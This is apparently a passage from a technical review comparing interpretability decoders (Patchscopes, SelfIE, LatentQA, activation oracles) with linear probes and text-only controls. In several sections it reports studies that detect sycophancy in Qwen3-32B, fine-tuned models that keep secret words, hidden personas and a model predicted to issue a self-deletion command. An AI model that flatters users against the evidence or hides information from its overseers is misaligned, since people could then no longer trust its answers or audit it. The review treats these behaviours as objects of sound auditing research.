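The Patchscope's extra attempts, one for each receiving layer, may have helped most with the phase of a substance, where it scored 91.9%. Its accuracy on that relation barely changed with the layer that supplied the activation (a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 5.1 to 18.7 on the other relations). Perhaps every layer holds the phase, or perhaps 28 texts about the phase of something will usually include the right word whatever the activation holds.

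The scores in the table are averages over all the layers from which Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations. Averaging keeps a lucky choice of layer from favouring either method, but it also mixes good layers with bad ones. The Patchscope beat the probe in early layers, matched or beat it in middle layers, and had nearly all its losses in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late activations shift towards predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder to extract. A user would choose a good layer for each tool, and the averages do not show which tool would do better at its chosen layer.

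The significance tests need similar care because they compare the two methods' accuracies layer by layer, so the sample consists of layers. These are not independent observations, since all the layers process the same passages and neighbouring layers have similar activations. A tiny p-value here means that the gap persists across layers, but it doesn't measure how much the gap would change with another thirty fruits or companies.

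### The borrowed probe in LatentQA

Pan and colleagues compared their decoder on Llama 3 with probe scores for GPT-J, which they copied from the Patchscopes paper into a table headed with the Llama model's name. They did not fit a probe to Llama 3. Their 32.2-point advantage therefore reflects both the difference between decoder and probe and the difference between the two target models. GPT-J is older and smaller than Llama 3, and its activations may identify athletes or products less well.

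Several things besides the model also differed. The decoder's scores are averages over the first 15 layers of Llama 3, while the probe's are averages over all the layers of GPT-J. The decoder received activations from the phrase containing the subject, while the probe received a single vector from the last token of the name. Pan and colleagues describe their error margins as 99% confidence intervals, but the probe's are standard deviations across layers, taken from the original paper.

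The Patchscope results suggest how much such changes can matter. On the six shared relations, Patchscope averaged 52.5% with GPT-J and 32.2% with Llama 3, below the borrowed probe's 38.2%. Llama 3 is not obviously harder to read, since the LatentQA decoder did well on it. Scoring may explain part of the drop, because Pan and colleagues do not describe a search over receiving layers. If so, the original Patchscope's lead over the probe depended partly on that search.

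Their comparison between the LatentQA decoder and the Patchscope is sounder, because both read the same model. The decoder did better on all six relations, although it had been trained on 16,732 question-answer examples and the Patchscope on none. None of the six relation questions appeared in that training data. Pan and colleagues also chose the decoder's layers without using these tasks. They took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0 because, of all 25 combinations of five source layers and five receiving layers, this pair had the lowest loss on a separate LatentQA evaluation set.

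The decoder averaged 90.4% on athletes' sports across 15 layers, so it must have done well on nearly all of them, including some near the start of the network, where activations mostly identify the words of the text. This suggests that the decoder recovered a name, such as LeBron James, and had learned from other text that he plays basketball. That method would work equally well at all these layers.

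### Two possible states in a text game

The probe comparison for SelfIE was the fairest of the three. Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text-based games, to make 12,900 short descriptions of actions and objects. At the end of each description, a given object is in one state and not in another, for example open rather than closed. They took LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's activation at the last mention of the object and asked SelfIE to choose between only those two states. The probe read the same activation and chose between the same two states. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 3,400 descriptions.

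Chen and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples for the probe from 1 to 100, and fitted another probe to the full training set. SelfIE's accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80% with activations from later layers, roughly matching the probe with 100 examples. They concluded that SelfIE's descriptions are faithful to the information in the activations.

That conclusion is too strong. SelfIE reports recovering 60% to 80% of the information about an object's state, but these figures are accuracies on a two-way choice, where guessing gets 50%. If the two answers are equally common and the errors fall evenly, 60% accuracy conveys 0.03 bits out of a possible 1, and 80% conveys 0.28. The probe trained on 100 examples is also a weak baseline, because its matrix has millions of weights. The probe trained on all 9,500 examples is a better guide to what the activation holds, but the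 claim of equal performance covers only the 100-example probe.

The scoring rule also leaves some doubt, because it counted a reply as correct if it contained the true state, so a reply that repeated both options would pass. The rule also doesn't account for what the model would have answered without the activation. If the game's doors are usually closed and the model answers "closed" by default, it can do better than chance without the activation. Chen and colleagues' relevancy score could have helped detect this, but they did not use it to grade these answers.

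### Rivals other than a classifier

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with a better-trained linear method, the tuned lens, on another task. Each method had to predict from a middle-layer activation which token the model would rank first in its final output. The tuned lens learns a linear map (plus a constant) from each layer to the last one and then applies the model's final matrix. They fitted it to 10,000 text samples and tested both methods on 2,000 more. The Patchscope prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat whatever token the activation represents. They inserted each activation only at the layer it came from, so the Patchscope made one prediction per activation.

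From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope matched the model's final prediction more often than the tuned lens did in all four models tested. In the first ten layers, the tuned lens was slightly better. This result is better evidence for Patchscopes than the attribute test was, because the linear method had plenty of training data and both methods could name any token. However, the Patchscope can use the model's remaining layers, which the tuned lens skips.

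Another test had no trained baseline because the right answers could not be listed in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 13B describe activations from the last token of a name, then compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions from the first two layers were of a country in the United Kingdom, those from layer 4 were of a royal title, and those from layer 6 were of Diana herself. Across 400 names, the match with Wikipedia improved over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined. The method itself may cause the decline. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions from layer 7 onwards were about the prompt's placeholder "x", which the earlier layers still process when the activation is inserted at a later layer. A poor description of an activation from a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the activation no longer contains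 the information.

Pan and colleagues tested whether their decoder could identify a hidden persona. A system prompt told the target model to pretend to be a particular person, and the decoder received activations from the user's message only. The decoder answered questions such as what the assistant's most famous discovery was, and GPT-4 used the answers to pick the likeliest name from a list of 25. For comparison, GPT-4 also guessed from the written conversation, including the target model's reply. In one case the reply mentioned a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, but the decoder answered "information theory", which is Shannon's work.

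The decoder beat GPT-4 by 18.7 points on a list of only scientists and by 2.7 points on a more varied list. It beat SelfIE by more than 75 points on both lists, so SelfIE identified at most about a quarter of the personas. All the methods got another conversation after a wrong guess, up to five in total. Random picks from 25 names would succeed about 18% of the time over five tries.

The activations came from a model that had processed the system prompt, which GPT-4 never saw. The decoder's lead over GPT-4 therefore shows that the activations carried information about the persona that the visible conversation did not. A linear probe for that information would have been a useful comparison. Pan and colleagues ruled one out because a probe requires knowing the possible personas beforehand, but they gave GPT-4 a list of them. They could have fitted a 25-class probe to activations from other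 user messages. The omission is odder because the version they published at ICLR 2026 presents the decoder as a more expressive kind of probe.

### A checklist for fair comparisons

The table applies the same checks to the three comparisons with a classification probe.

| Check | Patchscopes | SelfIE | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples for the probe | Under 40 per relation in half the relations, before splitting | 1 to 100, and a separate run with 9,500 | As for Patchscopes |
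| Attempts for the decoder | One per receiving layer | One | One |
| Source layers | Average over all layers for both methods | Separate score for each layer | First 15 for the decoder, all for the probe |
| Possible answers | Any text for the decoder, training-set answers for the probe | The same two for both | As for Patchscopes |
| Same target model for both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decoder also run without activations | No | No | No |

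The easiest way to improve these comparisons is to train the probe on more labelled examples. Researchers can plot the probe's accuracy against the number of examples, as Chen and colleagues did up to 100, and continue until the curve levels off. The number of examples at which the curve reaches the decoder's score is the number of labels the decoder saves. If the curve levels off above that score, the decoder is missing something that a linear probe can find. No subject should appear in both the training and the test examples, because a probe trained on an example about France can memorise that France goes with Paris.

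Researchers can pick one source layer for each method and one receiving layer for the decoder, using examples they then leave out of the test. To make both methods choose from the same answers, they can compare the probabilities the decoder gives to the probe's candidates. A separate score for free-form answers would still be worth reporting, since much of a decoder's appeal is that it can produce the right word without a list of candidates.

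Karvonen and colleagues objected that earlier work had tested narrowly trained LatentQA decoders only on tasks close to their training, such as new attributes of a user, and had not shown how the decoders compared with other methods on very different, practical tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists generalisation as an open problem for LatentQA.

The check in the table's last row turned out to be the most important, because Li and colleagues later asked a model such extraction questions without giving it the activations, and their results changed how these benchmarks are interpreted.

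## Activation oracles and probes tested on the same activations

An activation oracle answers questions about an attribute without labelled examples of it, whereas a probe may need thousands. A researcher can measure how much accuracy the oracle loses in exchange by giving both the same activations and scoring them on the same held-out cases. The paper by Karvonen and colleagues that introduced activation oracles does not include this test. Researchers who tried the released oracles in 2026 came closer to running it.

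### Seven held-out datasets without a probe

The seven datasets that Karvonen and colleagues held out from training cover fairly simple attributes. The oracle judges whether a text is in a given language, whether a news story belongs to a given category, whether a sentence is about one person or several, whether a historical figure is male, and whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China. It answers three differently worded questions about each of 250 examples per dataset, and it receives a single activation from near the end of the text. Trained oracles score well above chance on these questions, while untrained models score close to chance.

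A linear probe would have been easy to add, because the labels already exist and four of the seven datasets come from probing work by Kantamneni and colleagues. Without a probe, one can't tell whether an oracle that gets, say, 85% right has recovered nearly all the relevant information in the activation or missed a good part of it.

A probe would also have helped to explain why the oracles did worse with activations from early layers. Their performance was about the same from 25% to 75% of the way through the target model, including at two depths not used in training, but much lower at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because early activations contain less of the relevant information and the oracles were not trained on them. If a probe fitted at the 10% depth did well, the lack of training would be the more likely cause.

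Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with other methods that use a model's internals, and the oracles matched or beat them on four auditing tasks, but none of those methods was a probe. They included the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Neither is trained on labels for the attribute being tested. For the test on invented people, Karvonen and colleagues explain that they could not fit a probe because often only three to five people shared a given attribute, such as a favourite food. As a rough guide to what is possible, they cite the 25% accuracy that Li and colleagues' probes reached on a related dataset.

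### Sycophancy in Qwen3-32B

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on tasks closer to practical safety work. For sycophancy, they also trained a probe on the same activations.

They used Scruples, a collection of moral dilemmas in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer on about 200 prompts when the user hinted at a preference. Jakkli and colleagues describe a test set of ten prompts with a hint and ten without. The model consistently answered A without the hint and B with it, and its written reasoning defended B without mentioning the user's preference.

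The oracle received activations from halfway through the model and questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" Jakkli and colleagues tried activations from every fifth token of the reasoning, from the formatting tokens just before the answer, and from the user's prompt. Most positions gave little signal. With activations from the assistant's whole turn, the oracle reached an AUC of 0.60. The dense probe reached 0.77. The post's summary lists about 0.55 for the oracle on sycophancy, but in the main text that figure is for predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

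However, Jakkli and colleagues scored the probe on the same examples they had used to fit it, and they warn that 0.77 is probably too high. The overestimate could be large. A linear classifier with $d$ weights and a constant can reproduce any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless some of the points line up in a special way. Activations in Qwen3-32B have 5,120 entries, so an unrestricted linear probe would separate twenty activations perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even if the labels were random.

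The actual probe scored only 0.77, so something must have kept it from fitting its training data perfectly. It may have had a strong penalty on large weights, or far more than twenty activations to fit, for instance one for each token. In either case, random labels would probably have given a training score above 0.5, by an unknown amount. Jakkli and colleagues could measure that amount by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe and scoring it on its training data.

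The probe also had an easier task than the oracle. In this test set the sycophantic replies end in B and the others in A, so the probe could learn from its labels to detect the letter, or the arguments that lead up to it. The oracle had no labels, so it could not learn that B went with sycophancy. So even if the probe had scored 0.77 on held-out data, that would not have proved that the activations represent sycophancy in a form the oracle missed.

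The flaw in the probe's score removes most of the evidence that a probe does better than the oracle, but it does not affect the oracle's own score, which is poor and imprecise. If the AUC was computed from ten cases of each kind, its standard error is about 0.13, and guessing would produce 0.60 or more about a quarter of the time. Several reasoning traces per prompt would reduce this error only somewhat, because traces from the same prompt resemble each other. An oracle with a true AUC of either 0.5 or 0.8 could have produced this result.

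### Whether a bias towards "No" explains the low score

Bauer and colleagues replied that such near-chance results come largely from the oracles' tendency to answer "No". In their own sycophancy test, this tendency led to an accuracy of 0.50 despite an AUC of 0.83. They also found that rewording the question changes AUC much less than accuracy.

They are right that accuracy can hide a useful signal, but Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUC, which does not change when a bias lowers every "Yes" minus "No" margin by the same amount. Such a bias therefore can't explain an AUC of 0.60.

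There is one exception. A researcher can compute an AUC from the oracle's final words alone, by counting each "Yes" as 1 and each "No" as 0. Most pairs are then ties, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR})$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of sycophantic replies for which the oracle answers "Yes". TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of the other replies for which it answers "No". The average of the two equals the accuracy on a balanced test set, and an oracle that always answers "No" scores 0.5. If Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUC this way, the reply would apply to their AUC after all.

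The two experiments also differ in their models and test cases. Jakkli and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, and Bauer and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, which has its own oracle. Both tests draw on Scruples, but the cases in one may be easier to tell apart than those in the other. The score of 0.83 is good evidence that an oracle can rank many sycophantic responses above honest ones, but it is not evidence that Jakkli and colleagues mismeasured their own oracle, so the reply does not explain their result. The obvious check is to score the Qwen3-32B oracle on the original traces by its logit margins.

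Bauer and colleagues also warn against giving an oracle too few activations. In one test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one. A shortage of activations doesn't explain the 0.60 either, because the oracle received those from the assistant's whole turn in that test.

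### Probes on nine reasoning tasks

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, March 2026) reports properly held-out probe scores for a similar sycophancy task and several others. The researchers wanted tasks on which reading a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning, or CoT) is not enough. They compared the probes with GPT-5.2, which read the CoT, and with TF-IDF, a classifier that uses only word frequencies, but did not test an oracle.

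The tests covered three kinds of probe. The linear probe normally reads the activation at the last token. The attention probe reads activations from nearly the whole sequence and learns how much weight to give each token. The third reads the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Many of the labels come from resampling, which means running the model repeatedly from the same point. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations of each partial trace. They labelled the trace "yes" if the model stopped reasoning after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded the cases in between.

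The score for yes/no tasks is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, called g-mean². Guessing scores 0.25, always answering "No" scores 0, and being right on 90% of each class scores 0.81. The table covers seven of the nine tasks and shows g-mean² unless marked otherwise. "Familiar data" means that the training and test cases come from the same kind of source, and "new data" means that they come from different kinds.

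| Task | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning soon? | Probes far ahead of GPT-5.2 | All probes above 0.90 AUC; GPT-5.2 worse than guessing |
| Will Gemma 3 27B issue a command to delete itself? | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes ahead | The same two ahead, with higher scores |
| Will Qwen report more or less confidence than usual? | No method above 0.48 | All near chance |
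| Is Qwen agreeing in order to please the user? | Linear probe 0.81, GPT-5.2 0.83 | Probes and GPT-5.2 near chance |
| Did Qwen adopt a "Stanford professor's" answer? | Linear probe 0.66, GPT-5.2 0.77 | Attention probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46 |
| Is this answer unusual for Qwen? | GPT-5.2 ahead of the probes | Most methods barely above chance |
| How undecided is Qwen at this point? (R²) | Attention probe 0.42, GPT-5.2 0.25, linear probe below 0 | All below 0 |

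In the last row, R² is the share of the variation a method explains, and a negative value means the method does worse than always predicting the average. The eighth task is to judge whether a piece of reasoning is unusually long for its prompt. GPT-5.2 did better than the linear probe on this task, perhaps because it can estimate a normal length from the prompt. The ninth task is to choose which sentences to keep in a shortened chain of thought, and the probes don't apply to it.

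The sycophancy task has better controls than the one Jakkli and colleagues used. In every test case the user states a preference, so a probe can't succeed by detecting that there was a hint. The preference favours A in some cases and B in others, so the letter is a much weaker clue. Ivanova and colleagues call a reply sycophantic if it follows the user's suggestion on a dilemma where suggestions shift the model's answers by more than 30 percentage points. The comparison replies come from dilemmas where the shift is below 5 points. No dilemma appears in both the training and the test data, and the test set has 1,937 traces from 55 dilemmas. The target model is again Qwen3-32B. A linear probe can therefore detect something closely related to sycophancy in its activations, which Jakkli and colleagues' training score could not establish.

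That something may be indecision, since the model was generally less certain of its answer in the sycophantic traces. A baseline that used only this uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues' oracle had the same AUC on its own Scruples test, though the match is a coincidence because the models and cases differ. But if the sycophantic traces in that test also differ from the others in certainty, an oracle could do well by detecting uncertainty, without detecting whether the model was trying to please the user.

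To test on new data, Ivanova and colleagues asked the model whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, again with a hint from the user. The probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance by g-mean², but their AUCs fell less. Ivanova and colleagues attribute much of the drop to cut-offs tuned on moral dilemmas, which did not suit sarcasm. Bauer and colleagues found the same fault in oracles, which ranked examples usefully but had badly placed cut-offs. A probe's cut-off is dependable only on data like that used to set it, so AUC is the fairer measure here for probes as well.

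Probes sometimes work on new data. Ivanova and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict when the model would stop, using chemistry questions, everyday dilemmas, reading comprehension and general reasoning problems, then tested them on maths puzzles. All the probes had an AUC above 0.90. Length could not explain this, because the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each band of 500 tokens, but it had only 58 cases. GPT-5.2 did badly partly because it predicted that the model would stop in nearly every case.

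Which methods rank highest depends on the tasks chosen. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* covers five tasks and emphasises the strong results of methods trained on task-specific data. The later *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026) covers nine and finds that narrow classifiers, language models that read the reasoning, and an agent with interpretability tools each perform best on different tasks. The later paper also gives more weight to results on new data, because methods often succeed on familiar data by using shortcuts specific to one dataset.

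### Oracles trained on the probes' tasks

An ordinary oracle is at a disadvantage on these tasks because only the probe is trained on labels for them. Bauer and colleagues removed this disadvantage by training oracles further on Ivanova and colleagues' tasks. They report that the oracles then matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly exceeded them. They don't give scores for the individual tasks.

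If the activations held these attributes mainly in nonlinear form, a trained oracle should have outperformed the linear probes. Nearly all the usable information may be linear. There may also have been too few labels to learn anything more complicated, since the task on reported confidence has only 286 training traces. A tie is also weak evidence on a task where every method scores close to chance.

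A linear probe can also be weaker than other probes. In the task on indecision, the attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar data, while the linear probe did worse than predicting the average. An oracle that receives activations from many tokens should be compared with a probe that does too. If the oracle only matched the linear probe on that task, it would still do worse than the attention probe, which is a much smaller model.

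The result also means that the oracle has little advantage on fixed yes/no questions once someone has collected the labels, because a linear probe does about as well with less compute. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complex open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, which a probe can't answer in words. They had hoped that narrow training would improve the oracle more generally, but it didn't at the oracle's current level of ability.

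### Oracles with a blind spot for one word

When a probe succeeds and an oracle fails, the oracle may have extracted the right information but produced the wrong words. Bersia and Gaintseva report an apparent case of this.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" or "wave". Cooperative copies give hints about the word, and strict copies refuse to discuss it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers as for a standard oracle trained on the unmodified model.

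The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was usually the worst at reading that model. On cooperative models fine-tuned only on secret-keeping data, the standard oracle named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Training on any secret-keeping model therefore lowered accuracy by about 23 points, and training on one with the same secret lowered it by another 36. All the oracles were less accurate on the strict models, and the differences between them were smaller there.

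The next table gives the secret word's rank in the oracle's vocabulary when the cooperative models are giving hints. Rank 1 is the oracle's first choice. Bersia and Gaintseva computed these ranks by applying each oracle's final matrix to its own activations at layer 33, near the end of the network. Each figure is the median over 30 prompts.

| Oracle trained on | "book" | "flag" | "leaf" | "moon" | "wave" |
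|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "book" model | 97 | 1 | 171 | 2 | 7 |
| "flag" model | 5 | 247 | 367 | 18 | 48 |
| "leaf" model | 34 | 13 | 8,788 | 29 | 47 |
| "moon" model | 4 | 3 | 68 | 267 | 15 |
| "wave" model | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 252 |

The worst rank in each column comes from the oracle trained on that column's word. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on a peculiarity of the model whose activations it decodes.

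The training data may explain this. During training, all the activations that the "leaf" oracle receives probably contain a trace of the word "leaf", but none of the questions are about it. The oracle can therefore ignore the trace without doing worse in training. Bersia and Gaintseva mention learned invariances of this kind as a risk, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### Where the word gets lost

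An oracle could fail to name the secret because the activation doesn't contain the word, because the oracle doesn't extract it, or because the oracle extracts it but doesn't turn it into the right output. The standard oracle's success rules out the first explanation, at least for the cooperative models.

To distinguish the other two, Bersia and Gaintseva fitted linear probes to the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five secrets the target model was keeping. At layer 33, with hinting models, the probes were right 93.0% of the time for the "leaf" oracle and 94.3% for the standard oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. The secrets were therefore about as distinguishable in the "leaf" oracle's activations as in the standard oracle's, even though "leaf" dropped from third place to 8,788th in its vocabulary. The information was still there near the end of the network, but it no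 longer led to the right word. Bersia and Gaintseva also tracked the rank across layers and found that the gap between the two kinds of oracle was small at first and grew sharply in the later layers.

Bersia and Gaintseva's third test was an ablation, in which they disabled part of the oracle to see what changed. Each oracle is the original model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds everything the model learned in oracle training. They switched the adapter off in a few layers at a time. Doing this in the early layers did not bring the secret word back, and doing it in the final layers had no systematic effect. The word's probability rose the most, and the most consistently, when the adapter was off in layers 18 to 23 of 36. They conclude that the fault lies in the oracle's readout, the path from its internal state to the words it produces. If they are right, the harmful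 change happens where that path begins, in the middle of the network, and the last layers only pass it on.

This location is less certain because the probes used activations averaged over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so they could detect the words the oracle had just written. Suppose the "leaf" oracle always answers "tree" when it reads the "leaf" model. A probe could then learn that "tree" goes with "leaf", whatever else the oracle's activations contain. Results from the early layers suggest this happens. According to the appendix, the target model's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, yet the probe for the "leaf" oracle is already right 98.3% of the time at layer 4. Information about the secret can only have reached layer 4 through words the oracle had already generated.

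Even so, the probe result supports the view that the fault is in the oracle's output. If the oracle's wrong answers differ reliably from one secret to another, it must have extracted something that distinguishes the secrets. It may have extracted the content of the hints rather than the word "leaf" itself. Fitting the probe to the oracle's activations at the last token of the question would show what information they contain before the oracle writes anything.

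The entry point also affects how to interpret the ablation. If the activations enter at layer 18, layers 18 to 23 are the first to process them, so switching off the adapter there could repair how the oracle reads the activations as well as how it turns them into words. This would also explain why switching off the adapter in earlier layers has no effect, since those layers run before the activations enter. The ablation shows that the adapter's middle layers contribute to the failure, but the evidence that they affect the output rather than the input comes mostly from the probes and the vocabulary ranks.

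Bersia and Gaintseva fitted probes to the target models to tell the five secrets and the unmodified model apart. The probes were right more than 98% of the time in every condition, even when the target model was doing arithmetic or answering unrelated factual questions. On those unrelated prompts, the standard oracle ranked "leaf" about 62,000th for the cooperative "leaf" model. These two results don't establish that the oracle missed a word that was present in the activations, because activations from the same fine-tuned copies appear in both the training and the test folds. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may therefore be identifying each copy by some side effect of its fine-tuning. They also report that probes transfer between cooperative and strict copies, which suggests a trace of the word itself, but that check did not include the unrelated prompts.

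Bauer and colleagues are excited about training oracles on activations from fine-tuned models, because it might help the oracles describe how a model has changed. Bersia and Gaintseva's result is a reason not to do this with a single fine-tuned model, since the oracle may learn to ignore the change it is supposed to report. Training one oracle on many models with different secrets might avoid the problem, because no single secret word would be present in all the training activations. Until someone tests that, the oracle trained on the unmodified model is the safer choice.

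## Control tests that withhold the activations

A probe and a decoder both receive the activation, so comparing them can't show whether the decoder needed it. A more direct test is to withhold the activation and ask the same questions again. There are several ways to do this, which differ in what the answering model still receives as input.

| Control | What the answering model receives | What a score as high as the decoder's means |
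|---|---|---|
| Run without activations | The question | The question or the decoder's own knowledge is enough to pass |
| Input-only baseline | The question and the original text | Reading the text is enough to pass |
| Inversion baseline | The question and a text rebuilt from the activations | The activations preserve enough of the text to pass |

### Six kinds of fact, with and without activations

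Li and colleagues ran the input-only baseline on the six relations that Pan and colleagues had used to test LatentQA. The target model and the decoder were both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the first experiment and both Ministral-8B-Instruct in the second. For the baseline in each experiment, they gave the same model, without further training, the source text followed by the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The decoders' scores are averages over activations from the first 15 layers.

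| Relation | Questions | LatentQA, Llama | Patchscopes, Llama | Text only, Llama | LatentQA, Ministral | Patchscopes, Ministral | Text only, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
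| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues conclude that neither decoder beats a model that only reads the text. The averages across relations support this, but on Llama the LatentQA decoder did significantly better on athletes' positions and sports, the two relations with the most questions. Weighting every question equally, instead of every relation, puts the decoder ahead by 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama and behind by 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral. The LatentQA decoder and the text-only model are roughly level, although the 20-token limit may count against the text-only model's longer answers.

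The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. They attribute this to non-determinism, but random variation alone would not normally raise all six scores at once. Both averages are well below the text-only model's 0.64.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The text-only model reads the original words, while the decoder receives only vectors. Li and colleagues therefore checked how much of the text the vectors preserve. They trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a passage from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to a text-only model.

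The inverter recovered the text almost word for word when it received activations from every token, as the LatentQA decoder does. It scored 95.5 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives an exact copy 100. The table compares answers based on the rebuilt text with the LatentQA decoder's answers from the same layer. For Llama, Li and colleagues also tested a text-only model they had trained on the LatentQA questions, with text in place of activations.

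| Relation | Decoder, Llama | Rebuilt text, ordinary Llama | Rebuilt text, LatentQA-trained Llama | Decoder, Ministral | Rebuilt text, ordinary Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
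| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

On Llama, the ordinary model matches or beats the decoder on four relations and scores 7 to 10 points lower on the two about athletes. The LatentQA-trained model scores 44 points below the decoder on sport. Text lost in rebuilding can't explain these gaps, because the ordinary model's scores from the rebuilt text are all within a point of its scores from the original. The LatentQA-trained model must be worse at answering the question about sport.

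Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better when both methods use a single layer, but the LatentQA decoder outperforms it on athletes. This is the best sign in these results that a decoder got information from the activations that a reader of the text did not. Llama may have already computed the athlete's sport by layer 15. The evidence is weak, though, because the text-only model does better on sport with Ministral.

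The control can also show, without a probe, that a decoder is missing information the activations contain. In the Ministral result for constellations, the activations preserve the star's name, and Ministral names the right constellation 67% of the time when given the rebuilt text, but the decoder does so only 40% of the time.

Rebuilding a text from one activation is much harder. The better of two inverters, the small model T5-Base, scored 13 on BLEU. Answers based on its rough reconstructions still matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but fell well short on athletes and stars. On sport, the two text-only models scored 0.32 and 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Patchscopes. Much of that gap comes from the many attempts Patchscopes makes. With one receiving layer, it scored only 0.16 on sport.

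The rough texts may also contain information that the target model inferred, which raises a doubt about the method. From a phrase about a team moving to Pizza Hut Park, a soccer stadium in Texas, T5-Base produced one about a move to the Emirates Stadium, a soccer stadium in London. A text-only model could still identify the sport from this text. But the target model may have inferred that the phrase was about soccer, and the inverter's choice of stadium may reflect that inference. Li and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely because they trained the inverters to reproduce the text exactly. However, an inverter that can't recover a name has to write something plausible, and the target model's inferences can affect what it writes.

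*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turned inversion into a decoding method. An inverter rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from its last activation, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the method scored 0.458 out of 1 after ordinary training, slightly below a LatentQA decoder (0.475) and above an activation oracle (0.423). The researchers then sampled eight rebuilt texts per activation and trained the inverter towards those that allowed correct answers and kept the right names and numbers. After four rounds of this training, the method scored 0.608.

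Some of this gain may be specific to the grader, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. The rebuilt texts also grew from an average of 27 words to 49, and the share of highly repetitive ones rose from under 1% to 28%. Even so, recovering the text is clearly a good way to answer questions about it, so a decoder's success on such questions is no evidence that it does more than recover the text.

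### What a tie with the text-only model means

The LatentQA decoder never saw the source text, so its correct answers must have drawn on the activations. Li and colleagues' experiment with mismatched models supports this, because the questions and the decoder's general knowledge were not enough on their own. A Ministral decoder they trained on Llama's activations scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six relations. Given activations from a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, it answered that the dish came from Japan.

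The tie shows that this benchmark can't distinguish two ways of using the activations. Given activations from a phrase about a New Zealand coin, the decoder may read a currency that the target model retrieved, or it may read only "New Zealand" and supply the currency itself. A text-only model can also supply the currency, so a high score isn't evidence that the decoder read it from the activations. The tie doesn't prove that the decoder supplied the currency itself either, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

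A tie was likely in this experiment in any case. Li and colleagues argue that a decoder with access to privileged information should beat the text-only model, but the text-only model is the same model as the target. When it reads the source text, it computes essentially the same activations and can use them in its later layers, so it has access to whatever the target computed as well as the text.

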